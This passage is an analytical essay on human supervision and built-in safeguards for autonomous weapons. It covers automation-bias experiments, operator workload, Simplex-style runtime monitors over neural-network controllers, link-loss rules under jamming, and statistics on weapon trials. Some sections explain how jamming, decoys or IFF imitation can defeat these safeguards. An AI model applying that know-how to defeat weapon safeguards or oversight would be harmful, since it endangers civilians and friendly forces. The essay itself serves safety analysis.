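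Article 36 objects on legal grounds to letting planners treat an operation of any size as one attack. The Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol places duties on people who "plan or decide upon an attack", including checking the target and cancelling the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. If an attack can be any size, one early judgment could cover everything a weapon does. An order to destroy armoured vehicles in an area of four square kilometres within ten minutes is fairly specific. The same order for a province of 10,000 square kilometres over 30 days covers 2,500 times the area for 4,320 times as long. The same general might approve both, but he could know very little about the individual attacks in the second.

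Planning and supervision therefore protect against different mistakes. Planning can keep a weapon out of places where it works badly, and a late check can catch what has changed since the plan was made. The faster the relevant facts change, the later the check must be. Empty ocean may stay empty for hours, while a road can fill with refugees in minutes. At Minab the planners missed a change that was years old, and someone looking at a recent image just before the launch might have noticed it.

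## How well operators catch a weapon's errors

An operator making a late check can prevent a wrong attack only if they have time to look, information that reveals the mistake, attention at the right moment, the skill to judge what is on the screen, and the authority to refuse. An operator who has each of these 90% of the time, independently of the others, will catch 59% of errors (0.9⁵). If any one of them is always missing, the operator will catch none.

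### Time

A missile that flies at 700 metres a second and is 25 kilometres away when the radar detects it will arrive in about 36 seconds:

25,000 m / 700 m/s ≈ 36 s

The operator gets only part of this time. Suppose the computer needs five seconds to establish a steady track, and the ship must fire while the missile is still 7 kilometres, or ten seconds, away.

| Distance at detection | Time to impact | Time left for the operator |
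|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 71 s | 56 s |
| 25 km | 36 s | 21 s |
| 10 km | 14 s | None |

In 21 seconds a trained person can compare the track with a list of friendly flights, but probably can't call headquarters and wait for an answer. A radar that detects the missile earlier helps more than a faster operator.

The calculation doesn't justify automatic mode against every airborne target. A propeller-driven drone at 50 metres a second takes more than eight minutes to cover the same 25 kilometres. A crew has time to check one such drone, though perhaps not 30 at once.

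### One supervisor and many weapons

Weapons that hunt for vehicles seldom have to fire within seconds, but one person may have to supervise many of them. Suppose someone supervises 20 weapons, each weapon raises six alerts an hour, and each alert takes 30 seconds to check:

20 × 6 × 30 s = 3,600 s

That is the whole hour, so the supervisor has no spare time at all. In practice he would fall behind, because alerts do not arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before he starts on an alert. Here *u* is the share of his time that checking takes up and *t* is the time per check:

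average wait = *u* × *t* / (2 × (1 − *u*))

| Weapons | Share of time spent checking | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 15 s |
| 16 | 80% | 1 min |
| 18 | 90% | 2 min 15 s |
| 19 | 95% | 4 min 45 s |
| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Alerts wait a long time well before the supervisor is fully occupied, and they wait longer when they have a common cause. If a snowstorm makes all 20 weapons raise an alert at the same time, the last alert waits nine and a half minutes.

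During the wait, a weapon with a human in the loop circles and may lose its target. With a human on the loop, a weapon that attacks unless somebody objects within 30 seconds will often attack before anyone has looked. The supervisor can catch up by spending ten seconds on each alert instead of 30, but then he may miss something he would have seen in the other 20.

Armed forces have a strong incentive to use fewer people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where 20 people using the Maven targeting software performed comparably to a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If both cells handled similar numbers of targets, each person in the newer one was responsible for about 100 times as many targets.

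More information does not help a supervisor who cannot absorb it in time. Larwood and colleagues distinguish advice that an operator cannot understand from advice that takes too long to understand. They suggest that after enough of either, an operator may start to ignore the machine or accept its advice without understanding it. They also mention a case from December 2023 in which an air traffic controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency.

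### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence, or to stop checking it. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable.

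The largest experiment on a military task, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most of these rounds, they then received advice said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was described as "still undergoing testing" or extensively tested, and whether the advice was right.

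Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

The main result, however, is about changed answers rather than errors. Half of the advice was right, so following it could correct a wrong answer, as advice is meant to do. Participants also had good reason to doubt their own answers, because they averaged only 2.65 correct out of five practice rounds, and guessing would have averaged 2.5.

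Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could see the right answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
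| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Only about half of these rounds contained wrong advice, so the chance of following a wrong recommendation was about twice the figure in the third row. The estimated chance was 8% for cadets and 18% for the public in a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

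The figures for rejected advice are doubtful. If about half the advice was right, they imply that the cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, even though the cadets were good at the task and would often have agreed with correct advice. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But the table's count of 516 is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which is about 524 (four ninths of the five rounds played by each of 236 cadets). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet answered correctly, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept the answer. If so, the experiment does not show that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The figures for following wrong advice do not have this problem, because a cadet who switched to the AI's answer must have disagreed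 with it at first.

### Whether the results apply to trained crews

The cadets are more like a weapon's crew than the general public is, but they were students on an introductory international relations course. They volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit and typically spent 12 minutes on the survey, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing sergeants, experienced officers and other branches of the armed forces next.

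Training may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment can't establish this because people weren't randomly assigned to receive it. The two groups also answered three years apart, before and after chatbots became common. The cadets were all at an American academy, and 72% were men, compared with 43% of the public group.

The experiment may also underestimate automation bias in a real crew. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more errors from automation bias with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Half the advice in the experiment was wrong, whereas a real crew may watch a good system be right for months. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. The supervisor of an automatic weapon must instead notice, without any prompt, that the weapon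 is about to do something wrong.

### Attention when errors are rare

*From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that problems of control can get worse as AI improves. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly argues that military AI systems that reduce mental work also encourage people to hand over their judgment.

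Making a weapon more accurate can reduce wrong attacks even if its supervisor stops catching errors. Suppose one in 1,000 of a weapon's alerts is wrong. A supervisor who checks 60 alerts an hour sees a wrong one about every 17 hours, or every second shift. If he catches 80% of them, two wrong attacks get through per 10,000 alerts. Engineers then make the weapon ten times as accurate, and the supervisor gets so used to approving alerts that he catches no errors. One wrong attack then gets through per 10,000 alerts.

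This holds only while conditions stay the same. If the enemy introduces a new decoy or camouflage that makes one alert in 100 wrong, 10,000 alerts will include 100 errors. An attentive supervisor would let 20 of them through, and the inattentive one would let through all 100. Attention therefore matters most in unexpected conditions, and a long record of correct alerts prepares supervisors poorly for them.

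Studies of language models have found similar problems. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found users spending less and less time checking a model's answers, and relying on them even when they knew the answers were wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". In a Princeton study, a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. These findings matter for officers who read AI summaries of possible targets, but less for the crew of a close-in gun, which doesn't produce explanations or flattering replies.

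### Authority to refuse

An operator who notices a mistake must also be allowed to act on it. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing orders require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation, not from the operator's bias. In a separate comment on Israel's Lavender system, they cite later reporting by The Washington Post and say that early accounts of officers having only seconds for each decision were probably incorrect. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. If they are right, a more careful officer could have done little about the errors that this level allowed.

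Fear of blame may also make operators hesitate to stop an automatic weapon. Psychological research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, though the research was not about weapons. An operator in the loop has to act for an attack to happen, but one on the loop has to act to stop it. If an operator on the loop mistakenly stops the weapon from firing at a real missile, he has caused harm by acting, whereas if he lets it fire at an airliner, he has only failed to intervene.

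### Loss of skill

People who leave a task to a machine may get worse at it and so become less able to recognise the machine's mistakes. Emelia Probasco of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, raised this kind of concern about the armed forces in a Foreign Affairs essay in August 2026. The essay examines how growing use of AI in operations and training could affect military decisions and human judgment, according to CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026). The Patriot crews whose skills atrophied before 2003 are an earlier example, although the Army had changed their training as well as their equipment.

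The most direct measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that tested whether doctors perform worse after using AI. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four centres in Poland, where 19 experienced doctors had started using software that highlights possible growths. They looked only at procedures done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced.

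Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). At the old rate they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients, 39 more than they did. The uncertainty is large, and the drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

According to The Hospitalist, once the centres had the software, they assigned procedures at random to be done with or without AI, so the doctors were not simply saving it for difficult patients. But the comparison over time was not randomised, and patients or seasonal conditions may have changed. Budzyń and colleagues were surprised that the drop was larger at centres with higher starting rates, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected. Chance could produce the same pattern,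 because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do less well in the next three.

Other researchers are more optimistic. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a "reassuring signal". A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, says there is little evidence on whether doctors learn or lose skills. The Polish result is therefore a reason to test crews regularly without their software, but not a reliable estimate of how much skill they will lose.

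Even a firm result from colonoscopy would apply only partly to weapons. The doctors had to find growths without AI, much as a crew must find targets when its recognition software fails, so the result doesn't measure how well they would have noticed the software marking something wrongly. The doctors had also learned to work without AI first, whereas a soldier trained on an automated system from the start may never acquire the manual skill.

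### The case for removing the person

If people tire, panic and misread displays, a weapon might make fewer mistakes without them. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, rejected correct information from their own ship. A computer doesn't tire during a night watch or misread an altitude because of fear.

An essay in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that people in systems that run at machine speed will hold up the process, then cope by approving decisions in bundles, deferring too much to the AI, changing its settings without permission, or even deceiving their superiors. At best this would preserve an illusion of human control, and at worst it would hide failures. On this view, a nominal human check is worse than none, because it slows the system down and gives commanders false confidence.

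An operator can also stop attacks that should go ahead. Suppose an operator stops 70% of wrong attacks but also 2% of right ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 alerts in two situations. The first is a ship at sea, where 99% of alerts are right. The second is a weapon searching near a town, where only 32% are right, as in the earlier example of a recogniser with 1% false flags.

| | Ship at sea | Search near a town |
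|---|---|---|
| Wrong alerts | 10 | 677 |
| Wrong attacks stopped | 7 | 474 |
| Right attacks stopped by mistake | 20 | 6 |

On the ship, the operator prevents seven wrong attacks but lets 20 missiles through. This probably does more harm than good if each missile could sink the ship, though that is less clear if the seven wrong targets were airliners. Near the town, the same operator prevents hundreds of wrong attacks and loses six targets, most of which the army could attack later.

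The accident record only partly supports removing people. The Vincennes crew was wrong, but an automatic system would have held fire only if its rules protected an airliner that did not answer warnings. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted the computer's mistake, so removing them would not have saved the aircraft. The West Point experiment does not support removing people either, because the cadets did better than an adviser that was wrong half the time. A fair test would give the same realistic alerts to a good system alone, to people alone, and to both together.

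The behaviour War Room predicts is plausible for a supervisor with 20 weapons, but commanders could give him ten instead. Wood and Rebera discuss another alternative, having a second machine supervise the first, since it wouldn't get tired or distracted. They accept this for some cases but think people can notice morally important details that nobody could write into a program. For example, a system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss a reason not to attack him. This objection hardly applies when the target is a missile, which nobody has a moral reason to spare. The argument for removing the person from each shot is therefore good for close-in defence, where there is little time and the targets carry nobody, but weak for weapons that hunt for vehicles or people.

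### Training, displays, delays and second reviewers

The aircraft experiments provide some evidence about remedies, most of it indirect. Hawley recommended **training on machine failures** for Patriot crews. The cadets' results are encouraging, but West Point teaches them about AI in general. Kahn and colleagues did not compare cadets who had practised with a failing system with those who had not, so the results don't show whether such practice works.

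**Displays that show uncertainty** could direct operators' attention to the alerts that need it. The experiments tested a crude version of this by describing the adviser as well tested or not. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the matched public group responded almost the same way to both descriptions. People with some training can evidently use information about reliability. But the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so it could not have helped them. A display that wrongly reassures operators could make matters worse.

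Explanations can also increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make people verify the output independently.

**Forced delays** make an operator spend a minimum time looking before approving. Their drawbacks are easier to calculate than their benefits. In the earlier example, a supervisor of 15 weapons is busy 75% of the time. An extra ten seconds per alert would raise that to 100%, so the army would have to give him fewer weapons. Against the missile detected at 25 kilometres, the same delay would take up nearly half of the operator's 21 seconds.

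**Second reviewers**, like second recognisers, help only if their mistakes differ from the first one's. Two people who each catch 70% of errors independently together catch 91%. But the cadets followed a human analyst's advice almost as readily as the AI's, so a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may repeat it. It is safer if both decide before seeing each other's answers.

Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. If trials show that one alert in 20 is false, an operator who approves 200 in a row has almost certainly approved some false ones, since the chance that all 200 were correct is less than 1 in 28,000. Monitoring would reveal inattention before it causes an accident. It takes little effort, because the weapon's log already contains the alerts and the operator's answers. But it works only if commanders are willing to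 reduce an operator's workload when the log shows that he has stopped checking.

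## Limits built into the weapon

Some safeguards work even if nobody is watching. Engineers can build a weapon that holds fire outside a certain area, shuts down after a certain time, or disarms itself if it turns the wrong way. These features limit the harm a weapon can do when it makes a mistake, though they don't make it better at recognising targets.

### The USS Tang

On 24 October 1944, the American submarine USS Tang fired her last torpedo at a Japanese transport in the Formosa Strait. The torpedo turned sharply left as soon as it cleared the tube, circled back and hit the Tang's stern about 20 seconds later. Nine of the 87 men on board survived.

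The crew had spent about an hour rechecking their last two torpedoes, inspecting the gyroscopes and making sure that the steering moved freely, according to the Navy's damage report, reproduced in ibiblio's *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*. They noticed the torpedo's turn almost immediately, went to emergency speed and tried to swing clear, but this only made it hit further aft. The Navy Department Library's *Tang (SS 306)* credits the submarine with 22 hits from the other 23 torpedoes of that patrol.

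The torpedo had one built-in safeguard, meant to protect the submarine from an explosion just outside the tube. The water turned a small impeller, which armed the exploder after a run of about 200 yards, or 12 seconds. But the impeller measured how far the torpedo had travelled, not how far it was from the submarine. At 29 knots the torpedo covered about 330 yards in 20 seconds, so it was armed by the time it came back. With an arming distance of 400 yards, it would probably have hit the Tang without exploding. The Tang's targets that night were all at least 600 yards away, but the longer arming distance would have left her unable to torpedo an escort that came within 400 yards.

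According to the report, the Navy was developing an anti-circular-run device. Such devices generally compare the torpedo's heading with its heading at launch, and stop the motor or disarm the warhead if the torpedo has turned too far. They work whether the cause is a jammed rudder or a wiring fault. But if the device takes its heading from the gyroscope that steers the torpedo, a faulty gyroscope may disable both the steering and the device. The limit can also prevent a homing torpedo from turning back towards a target it has missed.

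A circling torpedo may also have sunk the USS Tullibee in March 1944, as one did the Tang. The U.S. Navy's *H-008-3* states that it did, but the damage report says only that there is evidence for this. The Navy never fully fixed the same fault in its older Mark 14 torpedo.

### Limits on area, time, targets and shots

The table shows four limits that engineers can apply to most autonomous weapons.

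| Limit | How it works | What it contains | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | The weapon compares its position with a boundary and holds fire outside it | A weapon that strays | Wrong position, or a badly drawn boundary |
| Time | A timer disables the weapon | Errors that grow, and facts that change after launch | Faulty clock, or a crew that keeps resetting it |
| Target type | The software rejects everything that is not on a short list | Attacks on other kinds of object | Wrong recognition, or civilians who use a listed type |
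| Number of attacks | A counter blocks further shots until a person renews permission | Repeated mistakes | Cannot prevent the first mistake |

An area limit often depends on a time limit. Suppose a village lies one kilometre outside the boundary. The enemy jams the weapon's satellite navigation, and the error in its backup navigation grows by up to 100 metres a minute. After ten minutes the weapon could be over the village while its computer still places it inside the boundary. The timer therefore has to stop the search before then. Scharre thinks armed forces could lawfully use autonomous weapons in some situations without civilians, such as under the sea, if they restrict the weapons enough in time and space.

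A time limit would also have helped the Patriot battery at Dhahran. If the system had restarted itself every eight hours, its range gate would never have shifted by more than 55 metres. Each restart would have left the battery unable to track missiles for up to 90 seconds, so neighbouring batteries would have had to take turns restarting.

Limits on the number of attacks a weapon may make do the most harm when it is defending against a mass attack. Suppose a ship's launcher may fire four times before the crew has to renew permission, and missiles arrive five seconds apart, each needing one shot. If the crew takes 12 seconds to renew permission after the fourth shot, two missiles get through. Designers could have the launcher prompt the crew after the third shot, while one shot remains. That gives the crew a few more seconds, but a tired crew may simply renew permission every time.

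None of these limits corrects a bad order. In the earlier example, the loitering munition that attacked a lorry at a vegetable market was inside its search area and attacked a permitted type of target. A limit on the number of attacks would not have prevented the attack either, because a loitering munition can attack only once.

### Self-destruction and self-deactivation

A weapon that finds no target still has a live warhead. A self-destruct mechanism blows the weapon up after a set time or distance, as with the Phalanx rounds that the US Army used over land in Iraq. Self-deactivation makes the weapon harmless without an explosion, usually because the battery that powers its fuse runs down.

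Self-deactivation is generally more dependable than self-destruction because it needs a battery to run out rather than several parts to work. Suppose 500 loitering munitions come down without finding a target. If 95% of the self-destruct charges work, 25 live warheads remain on the ground. If the fuses also need battery power, and 99% of the batteries run down as planned, the expected number of live warheads falls to 0.25.

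The other 25 or so still contain explosive. A farmer who finds one can't tell that it has deactivated, and an enemy may be able to reuse it. A self-destructing weapon leaves less behind but may injure people nearby when it explodes. Either mechanism also disables a weapon that the army might still need. A minefield that deactivates after 30 days no longer protects a position on day 31, and an enemy who knows the setting can wait until then to attack.

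### Interlocks, abort commands and IFF

An interlock physically prevents an action until some condition is met, much as a microwave oven won't run with its door open. On a ship's gun, a switch can break the firing circuit whenever the barrels point at the ship's own mast. Even if faulty software sends a firing command, no current reaches the gun. An interlock can still fail if a part breaks or if a crew bypasses it to save time. It may also be too weak for the machine it restrains, as with the rope and steel poles that the gun in the South African trials reportedly knocked down.

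Opening an interlock can also release a launch order that has been waiting. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the Patriot fired as soon as crews switched its launchers from standby to "ready". A safer interlock would cancel all waiting orders when opened, so that a launch would need a new decision. The crew would lose a few seconds against a real missile.

An abort command tells a weapon to break off an attack. It can stop an attack that began correctly but has become wrong, for example because an ambulance has arrived. Unlike an area limit, it works only if somebody notices the problem, the link is working, and the weapon still has time to turn away. It also needs a secret code, or the enemy could call off every attack. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, warns that in the worst case an enemy could take over an autonomous weapon through a cyber attack. If an enemy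 takes over a command channel, one that can only stop the weapon is less dangerous than one that can also give it a new target.

IFF can stop a weapon from firing at a friendly aircraft that replies correctly, but the lack of a reply is a weak reason to shoot. If IFF had failed on 1% of the roughly 41,000 coalition sorties during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, about 410 friendly flights would have sent no reply. The Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, so missiles would have made up only about 2% of the objects that didn't reply. IFF also doesn't protect people on the ground or aircraft without the equipment. And if an enemy learns to imitate the reply, a weapon that always holds fire when it receives one will let the enemy through.

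### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Engineers often cannot prove that a complicated program will always behave safely, but they may be able to prove it for a much simpler program that supervises it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the standard design, called the Simplex architecture. It has four parts:

1. A complex controller, such as a neural network or a human pilot, does the normal work. Nobody has verified it.
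2. A monitor checks whether the machine is about to cross a safety boundary.
3. A backup controller can carry out a simple, safe action.
4. A switch passes control to the backup if the monitor detects a danger.

Only the last three parts have to be reliable. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks made while the machine is running can replace the advance proof that the backup is safe. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

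The best-known example in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters. A pilot who passes out in a tight turn or loses track of which way is up may fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory helped develop the system, and its *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to such crashes and claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of them.

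The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is near, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who passed out during a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 dropped from over three miles to under 4,400 feet and was less than four seconds from the ground when the system pulled it up.

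Auto GCAS must do no harm, avoid interfering with a pilot who is flying low on purpose, and prevent crashes, in that order of priority. This order probably helped pilots accept it, since they would be tempted to turn off a system that kept interrupting their attacks. The system also uses no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out, so engineers can inspect its rules.

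In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560. In service, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to a Lockheed Martin executive quoted in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force had predicted that it would save 10 lives and more than 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the fleet.

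The count comes from the manufacturer and may be out of date, since Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same total on a page that describes events of 2019 and 2020 as still to come. Some of the pilots might also have recovered without the system. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026) describes a Taiwanese pilot flying without it who passed out in December 2025, fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet and woke up when his wingman called him. But two other Taiwanese pilots died after passing out, in 2020 and 2022, so most of the claimed saves are probably real. The US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

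A monitor can fail along with the equipment it depends on. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that Auto GCAS cannot act if the mission computer that supplies its data breaks down. In April 2026, a glitch in a newly designed autopilot crashed a YFQ-42, a prototype drone wingman, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. A monitor could help with such a fault only if it detected the fault in time and the aircraft could still respond to the backup's commands.

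Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a monitor on a weapon would. Hills don't move and aren't disguised, a pilot almost never wants to hit one, and pulling up is nearly always safe. A weapon's monitor can check where the gun is pointing and how many shots the gun has fired, but no instrument measures whether an aircraft is hostile. Holding fire may also be fatal if the incoming missile is real.

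Driverless cars have a similar gap. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing monitors mainly protect the vehicle, for example from collisions, and do not check whether a command makes sense for the whole journey. Such a monitor on a loitering munition could keep it from hitting trees or leaving its search area, but would not stop it from attacking a farmer's lorry.

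### When the link is lost

Designers have to decide in advance whether a remotely supervised weapon will stop, return, loiter or continue if it loses contact with its operator. The best response depends on why contact was lost, but the weapon often cannot distinguish a signal blocked by a hill from one jammed by an enemy.

| Response | Accidental loss | Deliberate jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Stop (land or disarm) | Wastes the flight and may leave the weapon with the enemy | A jammer defeats every attack |
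| Return | Saves a reusable drone | A jammer defeats every attack, and may disrupt navigation on the way back |
| Loiter | The link often comes back | The drone uses up its battery within reach of enemy guns |
| Continue | The attack goes ahead, but nobody can call it off | Jamming no longer protects the target, but it blocks the abort command |

Loitering is a good first response to an accidental loss of contact. If accidental outages last 30 seconds on average and end at random, only about 2% last longer than two minutes. A drone that circles for two minutes will therefore usually regain contact. If it doesn't, somebody is probably jamming it, and the designers still have to choose what it does next.

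When a drone loses its link, stopping or returning is safest for bystanders, but it also gives the enemy a reason to jam. Suppose an army sends 100 drones against targets that pilots have already chosen. In 5% of cases, civilians arrive after the choice, and a pilot with a working link notices them 80% of the time and breaks off the attack. Every drone that carries on hits its target. Jamming raises the number of drones that lose their links from 20 to 90.

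| Rule | Links lost | Right attacks | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break off | 20 | 76 | 0.8 |
| Continue | 20 | 95 | 1.8 |
| Break off | 90 | 9.5 | 0.1 |
| Continue | 90 | 95 | 4.6 |

If the drones break off when jammed, jamming prevents nearly seven eighths of the right attacks, so the enemy has a strong reason to buy more jammers. If they continue, jamming prevents none of the right attacks, but wrong attacks rise from 1.8 to 4.6 because the pilots can no longer stop them. An enemy might also lure a drone towards something its pilot would refuse to hit, then jam the link.

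Hall lists the ability to keep operating without communications as an advantage of autonomy, and also calls for fail-safes to prevent unintended damage. A weapon that always stops when it loses contact loses that advantage in the battles an army most likely bought it for, so an army under heavy jamming will be tempted to let its drones continue.

In this example, continuing adds one wrong attack for every 19 right ones, which some commanders would accept. That ratio depends on a person having already picked each target. If the drones chose their own targets near a town, where only 32% of their alarms were right, continuing would add about two wrong attacks for every right one. A reasonable design would let a drone finish an attack on a target its pilot has marked if only a few seconds remain. In all other cases, the drone would loiter briefly and then return or disarm.

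This compromise still gives the enemy a reason to jam early, before the pilot has marked anything. Armed forces can reduce the problem by making the link harder to jam. A fibre-optic cable does this for small drones, but the drone can fly only as far as its cable reaches, and the cable may snag or break. Armed forces could also keep the rule secret, but an enemy who watches enough drones lose contact will probably work it out.

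### Limiting damage across a fleet

Limits on each weapon may not be enough if every copy fails from the same cause. To reduce the total damage, an army can vary the software, release updates in stages, or give each weapon a small magazine.

Suppose each version of a program has a 1% chance of making all the weapons that run it fail in a given battle. If an army's 100 weapons all run one version, the chance that all of them fail is 1%. If the army splits them evenly between two versions with independent faults, that chance drops to one in 10,000, but the chance that at least half of them fail rises to about 2%. Using two versions therefore helps if 50 working weapons are enough to hold off the enemy, but makes failure more likely if the army needs all 100. The army also has to pay for two programs, test both and train crews on how each one behaves.

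Staged release means giving an update to a few weapons first while the others keep the old software. If a new fault appears once in every 100 uses, five weapons that are each used 20 times have a 63% chance of revealing it. A 95% chance requires about 300 uses in total. In the earlier example of camouflage that changes every eight weeks, a two-week trial would leave the rest of the fleet with a current recognition model 50% of the time instead of 75%. Even a long trial may miss a fault with a rare trigger. No number of test flights on one side of the date line would have revealed the F-22s' software error.

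Small magazines limit what one faulty launcher can do, but their effect is less obvious when all the launchers share a fault. For example, an army could put 300 missiles in 50 launchers with six each or in 150 launchers with two each. In either case, every launcher has the same fault and fires two missiles a minute.

| | 50 launchers with six missiles | 150 launchers with two missiles |
|---|---|---|
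| Most wrong shots by one launcher | 6 | 2 |
| Most wrong shots if nobody stops the fleet | 300 | 300 |
| Most wrong shots if crews stop it after a minute | 100 | 300 |

The smaller magazines make a shared fault worse in the last case, because more launchers fire during the first minute. The army would benefit from smaller magazines only if it kept some launchers switched off. If only 50 of the 150 were on, a shared fault could cause at most 100 wrong shots before a person had to switch on or reload another launcher. But only 100 missiles would then be ready for a surprise attack, compared with 300 in the fleet with larger magazines. A commander who expected a mass attack would probably switch on the other launchers in advance, which would again expose all 300 missiles to the fault.

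## Testing and legal review before use

Before giving a weapon to a crew, armed forces need evidence that it and its built-in limits work. Engineers collect most of this evidence in trials, and lawyers then rely on it to judge whether armed forces could use the weapon legally. Trials can show that serious failures are uncommon, but can seldom show that they are extremely rare.

### What clean trials prove

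A weapon can complete 300 trials without attacking a wrong target and still attack one later. If it fails once in 1,000 uses on average, it has a 74% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. The rule of three estimates the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, which is about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure, at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication.

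If a weapon fails in a share *p* of its uses and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

If the true rate were above this limit, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

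| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Showing that a weapon fails no more than once in 10,000 uses requires about 30,000 trials without a failure, or more than eight years of testing at ten live trials a day. A programme of 300 trials can't reliably separate a very good weapon from a mediocre one. A weapon that fails once in 10,000 uses will complete all 300 without a failure 97% of the time, but one that fails once in 200 uses will still do so 22% of the time.

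A single failure in *n* trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n* (Cook, 2023, *First time seeing a rare event*). One failure in 300 trials gives a limit of about 1.6%. Engineers will normally repair the fault, but they can't simply count the other 299 trials as failure-free tests of the repaired weapon, because it differs slightly from the one they tested.

Earlier evidence can reduce the number of new trials needed. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, examines this approach. If experience with a nearly identical weapon counts as 700 clean trials, 300 new ones bring the total to 1,000 and lower the limit to 0.3%. Deciding how much the earlier experience should count is difficult, and it may count for nothing if the older weapon had a different seeker.

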